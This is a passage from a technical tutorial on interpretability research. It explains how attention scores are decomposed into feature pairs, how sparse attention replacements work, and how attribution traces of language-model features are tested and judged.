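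| Score gap | Weight on token 1 | Weight on token 2 | Head's contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 4.52 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 4.93 |

If two features each widen the gap by 2, the first one we add raises the head's contribution by 1.52 units and the second raises it by 0.41. Neither feature has a fixed share, as with the two inputs to the neuron in the opening section. A feature on token 2 can also raise the head's contribution by lowering token 2's own score, which widens the gap.

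For small changes, the effect of a token's score on the head's contribution is

rate of change = Aₖ × (vₖ − current contribution)

where vₖ is what token k would contribute with all of the attention. At a gap of 0, token 2 contributes 0.5 units in a frozen trace. Yet the rate for its score is 0.5 × (1 − 3) = −1, so drawing more attention to token 2 lowers the activation. A positive contribution in a frozen trace therefore doesn't mean that more attention to that token would help.

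On a minimal pair of prompts whose words line up, we can measure how much the attention weights matter. If a token's weight and value are A and v on one prompt and A′ and v′ on the other, the difference between its contributions is exactly

(A − A′) × (v + v′)/2 + (v − v′) × (A + A′)/2

Suppose the attention weight rises from 0.2 to 0.7 and the value from 1.0 to 2.0. The contribution then rises by 1.2, with 0.75 from the change in attention and 0.45 from the change in what the head copies. Comparing "He was caught" with "He never caught" the same way would show whether redirected attention explains part of what the search missed for the "caught" feature, at least for the heads that feed it directly.

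### Splitting a score into pairs of features

To explain a change in attention, we have to split the score itself. A head multiplies the residual stream at the current token by a matrix W_Q to get a *query* vector, and the stream at each source token by a matrix W_K to get a *key* vector. The score is their dot product, divided by the square root of their length n (64 in GPT-2 small):

S(t,s) = (W_Q xₜ) · (W_K xₛ) / √n

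Both residual streams are sums of features, so multiplying out gives one term for every pair:

S(t,s) = Σᵢ Σⱼ zᵢ(t) zⱼ(s) cᵢⱼ + terms with biases and errors

Here zᵢ(t) is the activation of feature i at the current token and zⱼ(s) is the activation of feature j at the source token. The strength cᵢⱼ is (W_Q dᵢ) · (W_K dⱼ) / √n, where dᵢ and dⱼ are the features' decoder vectors. It depends only on the weights and the LayerNorm constants. In models with rotary position embeddings, which rotate queries and keys according to their positions, it also depends on the distance between the two tokens.

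The following numbers are invented. An induction head at the second "Aunt" computes scores for "Sally" and "sad":

| At the current token | At the source token | Score for "Sally" | Score for "sad" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Aunt" feature | "Previous token was Aunt" feature | 2.0 × 1.5 × 0.8 = 2.4 | 0 |
| Query bias | Name feature | 0.6 | 0 |
| "Aunt" feature | Key bias | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Total | | 4.0 | 1.0 |

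The match contributes most of the score for "Sally". The last row adds 1.0 to both scores, so it has no effect on the attention weights, even though it would rank second in a list of the largest terms for "Sally". It's safer to rank terms by how much they differ between the two tokens. The total difference in score equals the logarithm of the ratio of their attention weights, so the gap of 3.0 here gives "Sally" about 20 times as much attention as "sad". Without the match, the gap would be 0.6 and the ratio about 1.8.

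Removing either feature in the pair removes the whole 2.4, so we can't say how much came from each. We can still trace each feature back separately. The "Aunt" feature comes from the current token, while the feature on "Sally" gets its information from the first "Aunt", through a head that reads from the previous token. This adds the first "Aunt" to the explanation, as the source of information that the induction head matches but doesn't copy.

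Listing the pairs is harder than listing contributions to an activation because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of active features. In the dictionaries that Ge and colleagues trained for GPT-2 small, the attention layers and transcoders before layer 7 have about 960 active features per token in total. That makes about 920,000 pairs for one layer-7 head and one source token. Using their SAE for the residual stream entering layer 7, which has about 80 active features per token, reduces the number to about 6,400.

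In *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, Franco and Crovella (2025) look for low-dimensional features that the model writes into and reads from tokens, and that cause an attention head to attend from one token to another.

### Matches and biases in GPT-2 small

Ge and colleagues combined this expansion with ordinary tracing. They traced the copied information, split the scores of the important attention links, and then traced the resulting features back.

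In the "WebM" example, the frozen trace led back to the first "M". When Ge and colleagues split the induction head's score into contributions from pairs of features, the largest came from pairing a "Web" feature at the second "Web" with a "previous token was Web" feature at the first "M". The feature at "M" came mainly from a layer-2 head that uses position information in layer-0 features to attend to the previous token. So the first "Web" matters because it marks the "M" after it as the token to copy.

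By contrast, the layer-1 head behind the feature for text inside square brackets attends to brackets whatever the current token is. Ge and colleagues attribute this mainly to a bias term in the head, paired with bracket features at the source. The frozen trace already identifies the right tokens here, because the brackets both attract the attention and supply the copied information.

Frozen attention hides more on "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", which GPT-2 completes with "Mary". Ge and colleagues give the following interpretation, which they call non-rigorous:

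1. "Mary" activates a feature for a name that follows "and".
2. The second "John" activates a feature that predicts "and", the word that followed the first "John".
3. The final "to" picks up this information, which activates a feature for retrieving a name that follows "and".
4. The heads that copy names match the retrieval feature on "to" with the feature on "Mary", and copy "Mary".

Tracing the last step with attention frozen attributes the prediction to "Mary" alone. Information from the second "John" is copied to the "to" position, but it affects the prediction through the query.

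### Attention in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, applied the method to the prompts that the earlier attribution graphs had failed to explain. To find out which heads carried each link, they first replaced the transcoders with SAEs on the residual stream at every layer. Each link then crosses at most one attention layer, so the program can record each head's share. The drawback is that links through MLP layers no longer have fixed strengths.

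A greedy path search doesn't need this change. For the citation feature, we could go straight to attn7[7] reading from token 35 and split that score.

On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the heads that carried "Sally" seemed to attend to names in general and, more specifically, to the names of aunts and uncles. Kamath and colleagues tested the more specific effect by suppressing the "name of aunt or uncle" features on "Sally", only where those heads compute their attention scores. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names instead.

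They also found that "Sally" got those features from another set of heads, which moved information from the first "Aunt" to "Sally". This movement was driven by first-name features on "Sally" paired with features for titles such as "Aunt" and "Mr." So the match in this model is broader than the textbook one, which requires the same word twice.

An attention score can also contain several independent matches. When the aunt is called "Mary Sue" and the prompt ends in "Aunt Mary", features for "Mary" pair with features for the token after "Mary", and features for the names of aunts and uncles pair with each other. The cross terms between these two matches are weak. A list of the important features on each side, without the pairing, would not show that the matches are independent.

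For the multiple-choice question, the important heads paired "correct answer" features on the options with a query bias and with features for contexts that call for a multiple-choice answer. Suppressing the "correct answer" features on option B and adding them to A or C supported this explanation. However, the researchers couldn't fully explain how the model recognises 1945 as correct, because error nodes hid the inputs from other tokens.

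The clearest case for splitting scores is a yes-or-no question. The model answers "Yes" when asked whether the color of a banana is yellow, and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both graphs, features on "banana" feed the features that lead to the answer, and the differences between the two graphs don't explain why the answers differ.

The difference is in which heads carry the information. One group, which Kamath and colleagues call *concordance heads*, attends from the color to "banana" when the two fit together, and *discordance heads* do so when they don't:

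| Pair of features | Effect on concordance heads' scores | Effect on discordance heads' scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yellow and banana | Raises | Lowers |
| Red and banana | Lowers | Raises |

The researchers then suppressed a "yellow" feature and added a "red" one in the queries of these heads. Attention to "banana" fell in the concordance heads and rose in the discordance heads, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". The same heads also distinguished "18+5=23" from "18+6=23", which suggests that their role is not limited to the colors of fruit.

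These interventions are good evidence that the pairs matter on the chosen prompts. The paper reports case studies rather than a test on a random sample, so it doesn't establish how often the method succeeds.

### Following queries and keys further back

Unpack, the signed attribution method from the previous section, includes attention scores in its ordinary backward pass. When credit reaches a source token through a head, Chen and colleagues divide it equally among three branches. The value branch traces the copied information, the key branch traces what made the source token match the query, and the query branch traces what set that query at the current token.

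They checked the branches against known connections in GPT-2 small's circuit for indirect object identification. For each head, they ranked the earlier heads by credit on 100 prompts:

| Head to explain | Expected input | Branch | Found in | Median rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copies a name to the output | Heads that suppress the repeated name | Query | 100% | 1 |
| Copies a name to the output | Heads that suppress the repeated name | Key | 48% | 10 |
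| Induction head | Heads that read the previous token | Key | 98% | 3 |
| Induction head | Heads that read the previous token | Query | 36% | 10 |

Earlier intervention experiments showed that the suppressing heads act on the queries and the previous-token heads act on the keys. With layer-0 heads excluded, Unpack gives both types of head their highest ranks in the correct branch, and the two correct connections rank 1 and 3. Including layer-0 heads moves these connections to ranks 3 and 7.

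The equal division is a convention, so a head that attends to the same place on every prompt still passes two thirds of its credit to queries and keys, even though changing them might have little effect. Unpack also divides each token's score without comparing it with other tokens' scores, so a component that raises every score equally gets credit for a change that the softmax cancels.

Chen and colleagues avoid this second problem by using a separate measure of influence on attention. They calculate how much an earlier component adds to a head's score for each source token, then take the standard deviation of those amounts, so adding the same amount to every score counts as zero influence.

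One test of the measure removed components from the input of later attention layers in five Pythia models and recorded how much worse the models predicted text. Within a layer, ranking components by the measure gave much the same order as ranking them by how much their removal hurt prediction, with average rank correlations of 0.72 to 0.86. This supports using the measure to estimate which components influence attention overall, but not to explain what one head does on one prompt.

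### Sparse replacements for attention layers

All of these methods explain the model's own heads one at a time, but a single head may be the wrong unit of analysis. A head can perform several unrelated functions, and several heads can share one function, much as a neuron can take part in many features. Researchers call this *attention superposition*. If we split one head's score, the result could therefore mix the function we care about with others.

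In *Progress on Attention*, an informal update from Anthropic, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues report evidence for it. They trained *multitoken transcoders*, whose features move information between tokens using a learned combination of the original heads' attention weights. When they restricted each feature to a single head, two to four times as many features had to be active for the same reconstruction error, and the features looked less interpretable. But these transcoders take their attention weights from the original heads, so they can't be used to explain why a head attends where it does.

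The same researchers tried to learn the query and key features directly, allowing each query feature to interact with only one key feature so that the number of pairs would not grow quadratically. With one direction per feature, they struggled to reproduce the original attention weights accurately without activating too many features. About a thousand induction features provided nearly all of the benefit, however many features they trained. Those features were often interpretable. For example, one matches surnames, and another matches syllables in words starting with C or K.

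A more ambitious approach is to replace the whole layer with many simpler heads. Jermyn and colleagues found a few interpretable heads this way but ran into training problems that they couldn't solve. He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, got further with a design called Lorsa. Each Lorsa head reads one direction from the source tokens and writes one direction at the current token, and only a few heads are active at a time:

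| | Pythia-160M | Llama-3.1-8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original heads per layer | 12 | 32 |
| Lorsa heads per layer | About 6,000 | About 32,000 |
| Active Lorsa heads per token | 64 | 128 |

Lorsa simplifies the copied information more than the attention scores. Performance dropped when He and colleagues shortened the query and key vectors, so they kept the original lengths and made groups of heads share query and key matrices. We still need to split a Lorsa head's score into pairs, but we only have to examine one head for each job.

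One Lorsa head for Pythia-160M performs induction for the word "you". If the current token is "thank", for example, the head attends to an earlier "you" that followed "thank". Its attention score comes mainly from pairing a feature for the current word with features for "you" and for the word before "you". Two of the original layer-5 heads contribute about equally to this function, so examining either one would explain only part of it. He and colleagues estimate that about a quarter of Lorsa heads correspond to functions that several original heads share.

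On the prompt "36+62=", three heads in the Llama replacement move information about the first number to the end. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, a second to last digits of 4, 5 or 6, and the third to last digits of 6, 7 or 8. 36 is the only number that meets all three conditions.

In an automated test on Pythia, Lorsa heads were about as interpretable as features of attention-output SAEs. Across 24 comparisons, Lorsa scored significantly higher in six and lower in three. But Lorsa is trained only to reconstruct the attention layer's output, and its attention patterns don't simply copy the original ones. A good reconstruction therefore doesn't guarantee that the original layer attends to the same tokens for the same reasons. Transcoders have the same problem with MLPs.

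OpenMOSS, which developed Lorsa, has since combined it with transcoders, so attribution graphs contain interpretable components for both attention and MLP layers. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* lets users generate these graphs for Qwen3-1.7B.

Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, change the model instead of replacing its layers afterwards. They give each link between two tokens an open-or-closed gate, and train the model to open as few gates as possible while keeping its prediction loss near the original. Training kept 0.22 percent of the links in GPT-2, with a target loss of 3.50 compared with 3.48 before. In OLMo-7B, a larger open model, it kept 0.44 percent, with a target of 2.29 compared with 2.25.

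On the tasks studied, up to four times fewer heads were enough to explain the model's behaviour, which made it easier to identify the heads behind a link. However, the gates act after the softmax, so a closed link still reduces the attention left for other tokens. An explanation of the retrained model also may not apply to the original, even if the two predict text about equally well.

### From scores back to activations

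A split score is in different units from the activation we want to explain. The rate of change given earlier can convert it, but the result can be badly wrong when attention is concentrated on one token. Suppose the head attends only to "Sally" and "sad", which would contribute 5 units and 1 unit respectively if each received all of the attention. With the score gap of 3.0, the head contributes 4.81 units. The rate for the score of "Sally" is about 0.18, so the estimated effect of the match of 2.4 is about 0.43 units. Removing the match and recalculating the softmax lowers the contribution to 3.58, a drop of 1.23, which is nearly three times the estimate.

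Recalculating the softmax takes almost no extra compute because the scores are already available. But when there are many source tokens, researchers still have to find the features that lowered the competing tokens' scores. Kamath and colleagues can list features' contributions to these scores, but they have no automatic way to pick out the important ones.

The recalculation also covers only one head, and others may compensate. To stop the model from repeating "Sally", Kamath and colleagues had to intervene on roughly 3 to 10 percent of all heads. When they froze the attention of the remaining heads, they needed to intervene on fewer than half as many. They suspect that when one head stops attending to "Sally", later heads attend to it instead.

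## Testing a trace

Attribution divides up an activation without changing anything in the model. To find out whether the activation depends on the components in a trace, we have to change something, run the model again and compare the results. The tests below start with the one that takes the least compute.

### Changing the text

*Token substitution* replaces a word and records the feature's new activation. It takes one run per text. The comma test on the citation feature and the two "caught" sentences are examples.

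Substitution is also a good way to check surprising de-embeddings. The Python dictionary feature in GELU-2L activates on a quotation mark that follows `':`, and it gets most of its context through head 2 of the first attention layer. In the de-embedding through that head, `:"` and `:'` ranked fourth and fifth, behind three tokens with no obvious connection to dictionaries. The researchers tested two of those three tokens by putting them before a quotation mark. They also tried "perhaps", which ranked fourth on a longer path through the first MLP layer.

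| Token before the quotation mark | Feature's activation |
| --- | --- |
| `':` | 4.535 |
| `))**(` | 1.038 |
| perhaps | 0.787 |
| `Î` | 0 |

Two of the three odd tokens do activate the feature, though weakly, and `Î` has no effect despite its high score.

Substituting a word simultaneously changes its embedding, the features computed from it and the attention weights. The test can therefore show that the word matters, but not which path its information takes. Replacing the year in the citation would test whether the feature depends on the year, but not whether that information reaches it through attn5[6]. If the activation doesn't change, the word may still contribute, because the same information may also reach the feature from another position.

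Replacing a few words that the trace leaves out is also worthwhile. If this changes the activation as much as replacing the traced words does, the trace has missed something. Each replacement should have the same number of tokens as the original, or every later position will shift.

### Removing a component's output

*Zero ablation* sets a component's output to zero and lets the rest of the model run as usual. *Resample ablation* replaces the output with the component's output on another prompt, which takes one extra run. Both measure the component's total effect on the feature, including effects through later layers and attention weights.

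Zero ablation is simpler, but later layers may never have received an all-zero output in training. Resample ablation uses a realistic output taken from another prompt, but the result depends on which prompt we choose, so it's better to average over several. If we ablate a whole attention layer, neither method shows which head or source token mattered.

Removing one component tests whether the feature needs it to activate. The opposite test removes all but a few components and checks whether those few are enough to activate the feature, as in the greater-than experiment on layer-10 features.

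### Patching a single path

*Path patching* changes what one component receives from another and leaves everything else unchanged. In GELU-2L, the direct-path de-embedding of the Python feature gave a high score to "corro", a fragment with no apparent link to Python. The researchers replaced the quotation mark's embedding with that of "corro" only in the input to the second MLP layer. The activation rose by 0.108, so the high score was correct for this path. For other tokens, such as "VERY", the same test revealed errors in the linear approximation.

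This precision makes path patching take a lot of compute. Testing every token in the model's vocabulary on one path would take 48,262 runs, whereas de-embedding scores them all with a single matrix multiplication. It makes more sense to calculate the scores first and patch only the few that an explanation depends on.

Some versions of the test will always agree with the trace. In the invented example, head 1 contributes 1.4 units from token 2. If we remove only that contribution from the target's input and keep LayerNorm and the attention weights frozen, the target's value must fall by exactly 1.4, because both calculations use the same dot product. This confirms that the code works. To learn anything about the model, we have to let some of the parts the trace held fixed respond to the change.

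### Injecting or suppressing a feature

A link between two features needs a more specific test. *Injection* adds a multiple of the earlier feature's decoder vector to the residual stream, and *suppression* subtracts one. We could suppress the surname feature tc6[21046] at token 35 and see how far the citation feature's activation at the semicolon falls. We could also inject the surname feature into a text that has a semicolon but no surname.

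Suppressing the earlier feature tests whether the later feature depends on it in that text. Injecting the earlier feature tests whether it can raise the later feature's activation, though it may never do so in ordinary text.

Both require choosing the size of the change and the layer, and they work best when the change is similar to what the model normally produces. In the linearization experiments, for example, the predicted effects of injections were accurate when the later feature was already active but wrong when it was off.

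### Where attribution and ablation agree

The zero-ablation comparison from the linearization experiments is the most direct evidence. For each of the five features, it used the 200 examples with the highest activations and another 200 spread over the activation range.

Overall, attribution and ablation were correlated, more strongly on the highest-activating examples. For the feature that responds to `('`, the correlation was strong on both the highest-activating examples and the others. It was weaker but decent for the feature that responds to "is" in religious and political text. For the Python feature in the two-layer model, it was decent on the highest-activating examples and much weaker on the others. For the other two features, agreement depended on how the researchers treated LayerNorm.

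Attribution can mislead even when a feature is strongly active, as with the 't feature. On one example, attribution assigned only 0.34 units to attention, but the activation changed by 1.12 when the researchers replaced the attention output with one from a text where the feature was off.

The 0.34 excludes the first token, which may account for part of the gap. The two numbers also use different baselines. Attribution compares the attention output with no output, whereas resample ablation compares it with the output from another text. If the replacement output would have contributed −0.78 units, the difference would be 0.34 + 0.78 = 1.12, even in a perfectly linear model. Calculating the replacement output's attribution would show how much of the gap remains to be explained by nonlinearity.

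### Why they disagree

Nonlinearity is the most general cause. Removing a component changes the slopes of later neurons, the attention weights and the LayerNorm constants, but a trace may hold all of these fixed.

Saturation is a special case of this. In the invented example, the positive contributions add up to 3.9 units and the activation is 3.0. Removing all of them brings the value before the ReLU to −0.9, but the activation can't go below 0, so it falls by only 3.0. Comparing values before the ReLU avoids this problem at the target, though earlier features and softmaxes can also saturate.

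Later components can also compensate for a removal, as other heads seem to have done when Kamath and colleagues intervened on the "Sally" prompt. GPT-2 small may be especially good at compensating because its training used *dropout*, which randomly switches off parts of a network and so encourages backups. A component whose removal has little effect may therefore still have contributed to the original activation. Removing it together with its likely backups can help show whether it did.

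In other cases, the intervention itself creates the effect. Zeroing a layer or injecting a very large vector can produce a residual stream unlike any that occurred in training, and later layers may behave in ways they never would on real text. A large effect is therefore more convincing if a smaller change has a proportionally smaller effect and an unrelated change of the same size has little effect.

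### Testing the explanation

Even a successful intervention doesn't show that a feature's label is right. In Goodfire's replication of the greater-than task, one influential feature activated just before the largest number in a sequence, including prices and percentages, so "greater than" seemed a reasonable label. On the prompt about a war that began in 1711, the feature suppressed year endings below about 15 and promoted later ones. But across about 100 starting years, its effect didn't clearly depend on the year given. Removing it on the 1711 prompt would probably make the right answers less likely, which would wrongly suggest that the feature compares years.

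Dunefsky and colleagues test explanations more directly in their blind case studies. They had to use activations, traces and weights to guess what each feature responds to before seeing any text that activates it.

Under these rules, researchers can still recover much of the prompt by de-embedding the active layer-0 features, as happened with the pieces of "Poeck" in the citation trace. So in the *restricted* version, they couldn't use any information about layer-0 features that came from running a prompt. They could still look up which layer-0 features had strong connections to a later feature, but they couldn't check whether those features were active.

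The paper mentions "six of the eight" restricted studies at one point, but its full table lists nine studies, seven of them restricted:

| Feature | Rules | Guess | What the examples showed | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| tc8[355] | Standard | Semicolons in academic citations | The same | Success |
| tc8[1447] | Restricted | The word "All" | The same | Success |
| tc8[6569] | Restricted | "Told" or "said" in an interview | The same | Success |
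| tc8[4911] | Restricted | "Though" or "although" at the start of a clause | The same | Success |
| tc8[6414] | Restricted | Largely uninterpretable, sometimes Cyrillic text | The same | Success |
| tc8[235] | Standard | Past-tense synonyms of "to catch" | Forms of "caught" | Mostly a success |
| tc8[2725] | Restricted | Not offering or providing things, perhaps in legal text | Not offering or providing things in general | Mostly a success |
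| tc8[479] | Restricted | Phrases like "with a total estimated …" | A local context | Failure |
| tc8[9030] | Restricted | "Biology" as a subject of study | Scientific subjects such as chemistry, psychology and economics | Failure |

Five successes out of nine is encouraging, since a guess could be wrong in countless ways. But nine features are too few to estimate a success rate, and the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 21 to 86 percent. The researchers also judged their own guesses, and their standard isn't always clear. The guesses for tc8[2725] and tc8[9030] were both too narrow, yet one counts as mostly a success and the other as a failure. A guess that a feature is "largely uninterpretable" is also easy to confirm.

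Tracing the interview feature, tc8[6569], was a more impressive success. The researchers traced three prompts. On each one, attn2[2] read from the token two places before the target, and the weights connected what it read to features for "In". Other contributions, from three or four places before the target, led to features for "said", "told" or "allegedly", and the current token led to "interview". The same pieces appeared in almost the same places each time, as expected for a feature that responds to a phrase such as "said in an interview".

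### How the guess for tc8[479] went wrong

The traces of tc8[479] looked quite different. Six of the 12,800 prompts activated the feature above 10, and the researchers traced three:

| Prompt | Words suggested by the trace | Working guess |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3511 | estimated, amounts, massive, total, averaging, frenzy, be | "The total is estimated to be …" |
| 668 | airport, total, population, crowds, estimated, length, with, a | "With an estimated length" |
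| 7589 | with, a, estimated, annual, revenue | "With an estimated annual revenue" |

The researchers built each guess around "estimated" because it appeared every time, and they set the rest aside as inconclusive. But the feature responds to passages about economic statistics in general, where such wording is common.

In hindsight, several of the words the researchers set aside were clues. Amounts, totals, populations and revenue all belong in statistical writing, even though they don't form a phrase. Hiding the text kept the researchers from looking for evidence that fit the examples, but they could still favor evidence that fit their first guess.

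The restricted rules made this mistake easier to make. On prompt 3511, attn8[5] contributed 8.1 units by reading from token 62, where a layer-7 feature was active. The weights connected that feature most strongly to layer-0 features for "estimated" and "estimate", so the researchers concluded that token 62 was probably one of those words. But the connections show only what could activate the layer-7 feature. By layer 8, the residual stream at token 62 could also contain information gathered from the whole passage, so the 8.1 units didn't have to come from one word.

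The researchers later recognised that the heavy use of attention was the clearest warning. On the first two prompts, most contributions came from earlier tokens, through several heads and with varied content. A feature for a fixed phrase should depend mainly on a few nearby positions, as the interview feature does. When many positions contribute and their words share only a subject, the feature more likely represents that subject.

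Once the blind part was over, a substitution could have tested this directly. If we replace "estimated" with another word in a passage full of economic statistics, a phrase feature should lose most of its activation and a context feature should lose little. Putting "with a total estimated" into a recipe would test the phrase without the economic context. Tracing some weaker activations would also have helped, because all three prompts came from the six strongest.

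### Interventions in larger models

Ameisen and colleagues tested their attribution graphs on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Their cross-layer features write to many layers, so adding a feature's output at each layer in turn could count its effect more than once. The researchers instead used *constrained patching*, which changes a feature's output over a chosen range of layers but prevents the change from affecting other MLP outputs within that range. The model then runs normally from the end of the range, except that the attention weights stay frozen.

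Many tests reversed the sign of a group of features instead of setting them to zero. The results mostly matched the graphs. For "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the graph had two separate paths to "basketball", one from the name and one from "sport". Suppressing the features on either path greatly reduced the score for "basketball" but had a smaller effect on the other path.

In Claude 3.5 Haiku's graph for "36+59=", one path works out the last digit and another the approximate size of the sum. Suppressing the features for a last digit of 6 disrupted the first path and left the second mostly intact, and the model answered 98 instead of 95. That would make sense if the model had added 9 to itself to get the last digit. By the same logic, suppressing the features for 9 should give 92, but the model answered 91. So the graph was enough to predict which part of the answer would change,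 but not the new digit.

These tests are less strict than they look. Feature activations are never negative in normal use, so reversing the sign is unnatural and a larger change than removing the feature. For the acronym prompt, the researchers also chose the range of layers that reduced the output score most, so the effects they report are close to the largest this method can produce. Both the graphs and the tests freeze attention, so the tests can't reveal influence that works by redirecting attention.

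In a broader test, the researchers compared the influence of one feature on another in the graph with the effect on the second feature of removing the first, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. If both measures were roughly normally distributed, a graph would put about three quarters of all pairs of links in the right order, compared with half by guessing. This is accurate enough to help choose which links to test, but those links still need testing.

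Another measurement compared the effects of the same change in the original model and in its substitute. One layer after the change, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. With a similarity of 0.8, the error would be 0.4 even if the substitute's effect were exactly the right size, so differences in direction can account for nearly all of the error. Over later layers, the direction gradually became less accurate and the errors in size became severe, especially with larger dictionaries. Predictions about the next layer are therefore much more reliable than predictions about a feature eight layers later.

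### Judging a published trace

- Check that the trace accounts for the whole activation, including dropped contributions, biases and transcoder errors.
- Look for at least one test on the original model that lets attention and LayerNorm respond.
- Find out what each removed component was compared with: zero, its output on another text, or its own output reversed.
- See whether the researchers also changed words or features that the trace leaves out.
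- Prefer explanations based on several prompts, including weak activations and similar texts where the feature stays off.
- Be suspicious of a precise phrase as a label if many heads and positions contribute.
- Ask whether the researchers settled on the label before they saw the examples, and whether they report the cases that failed.
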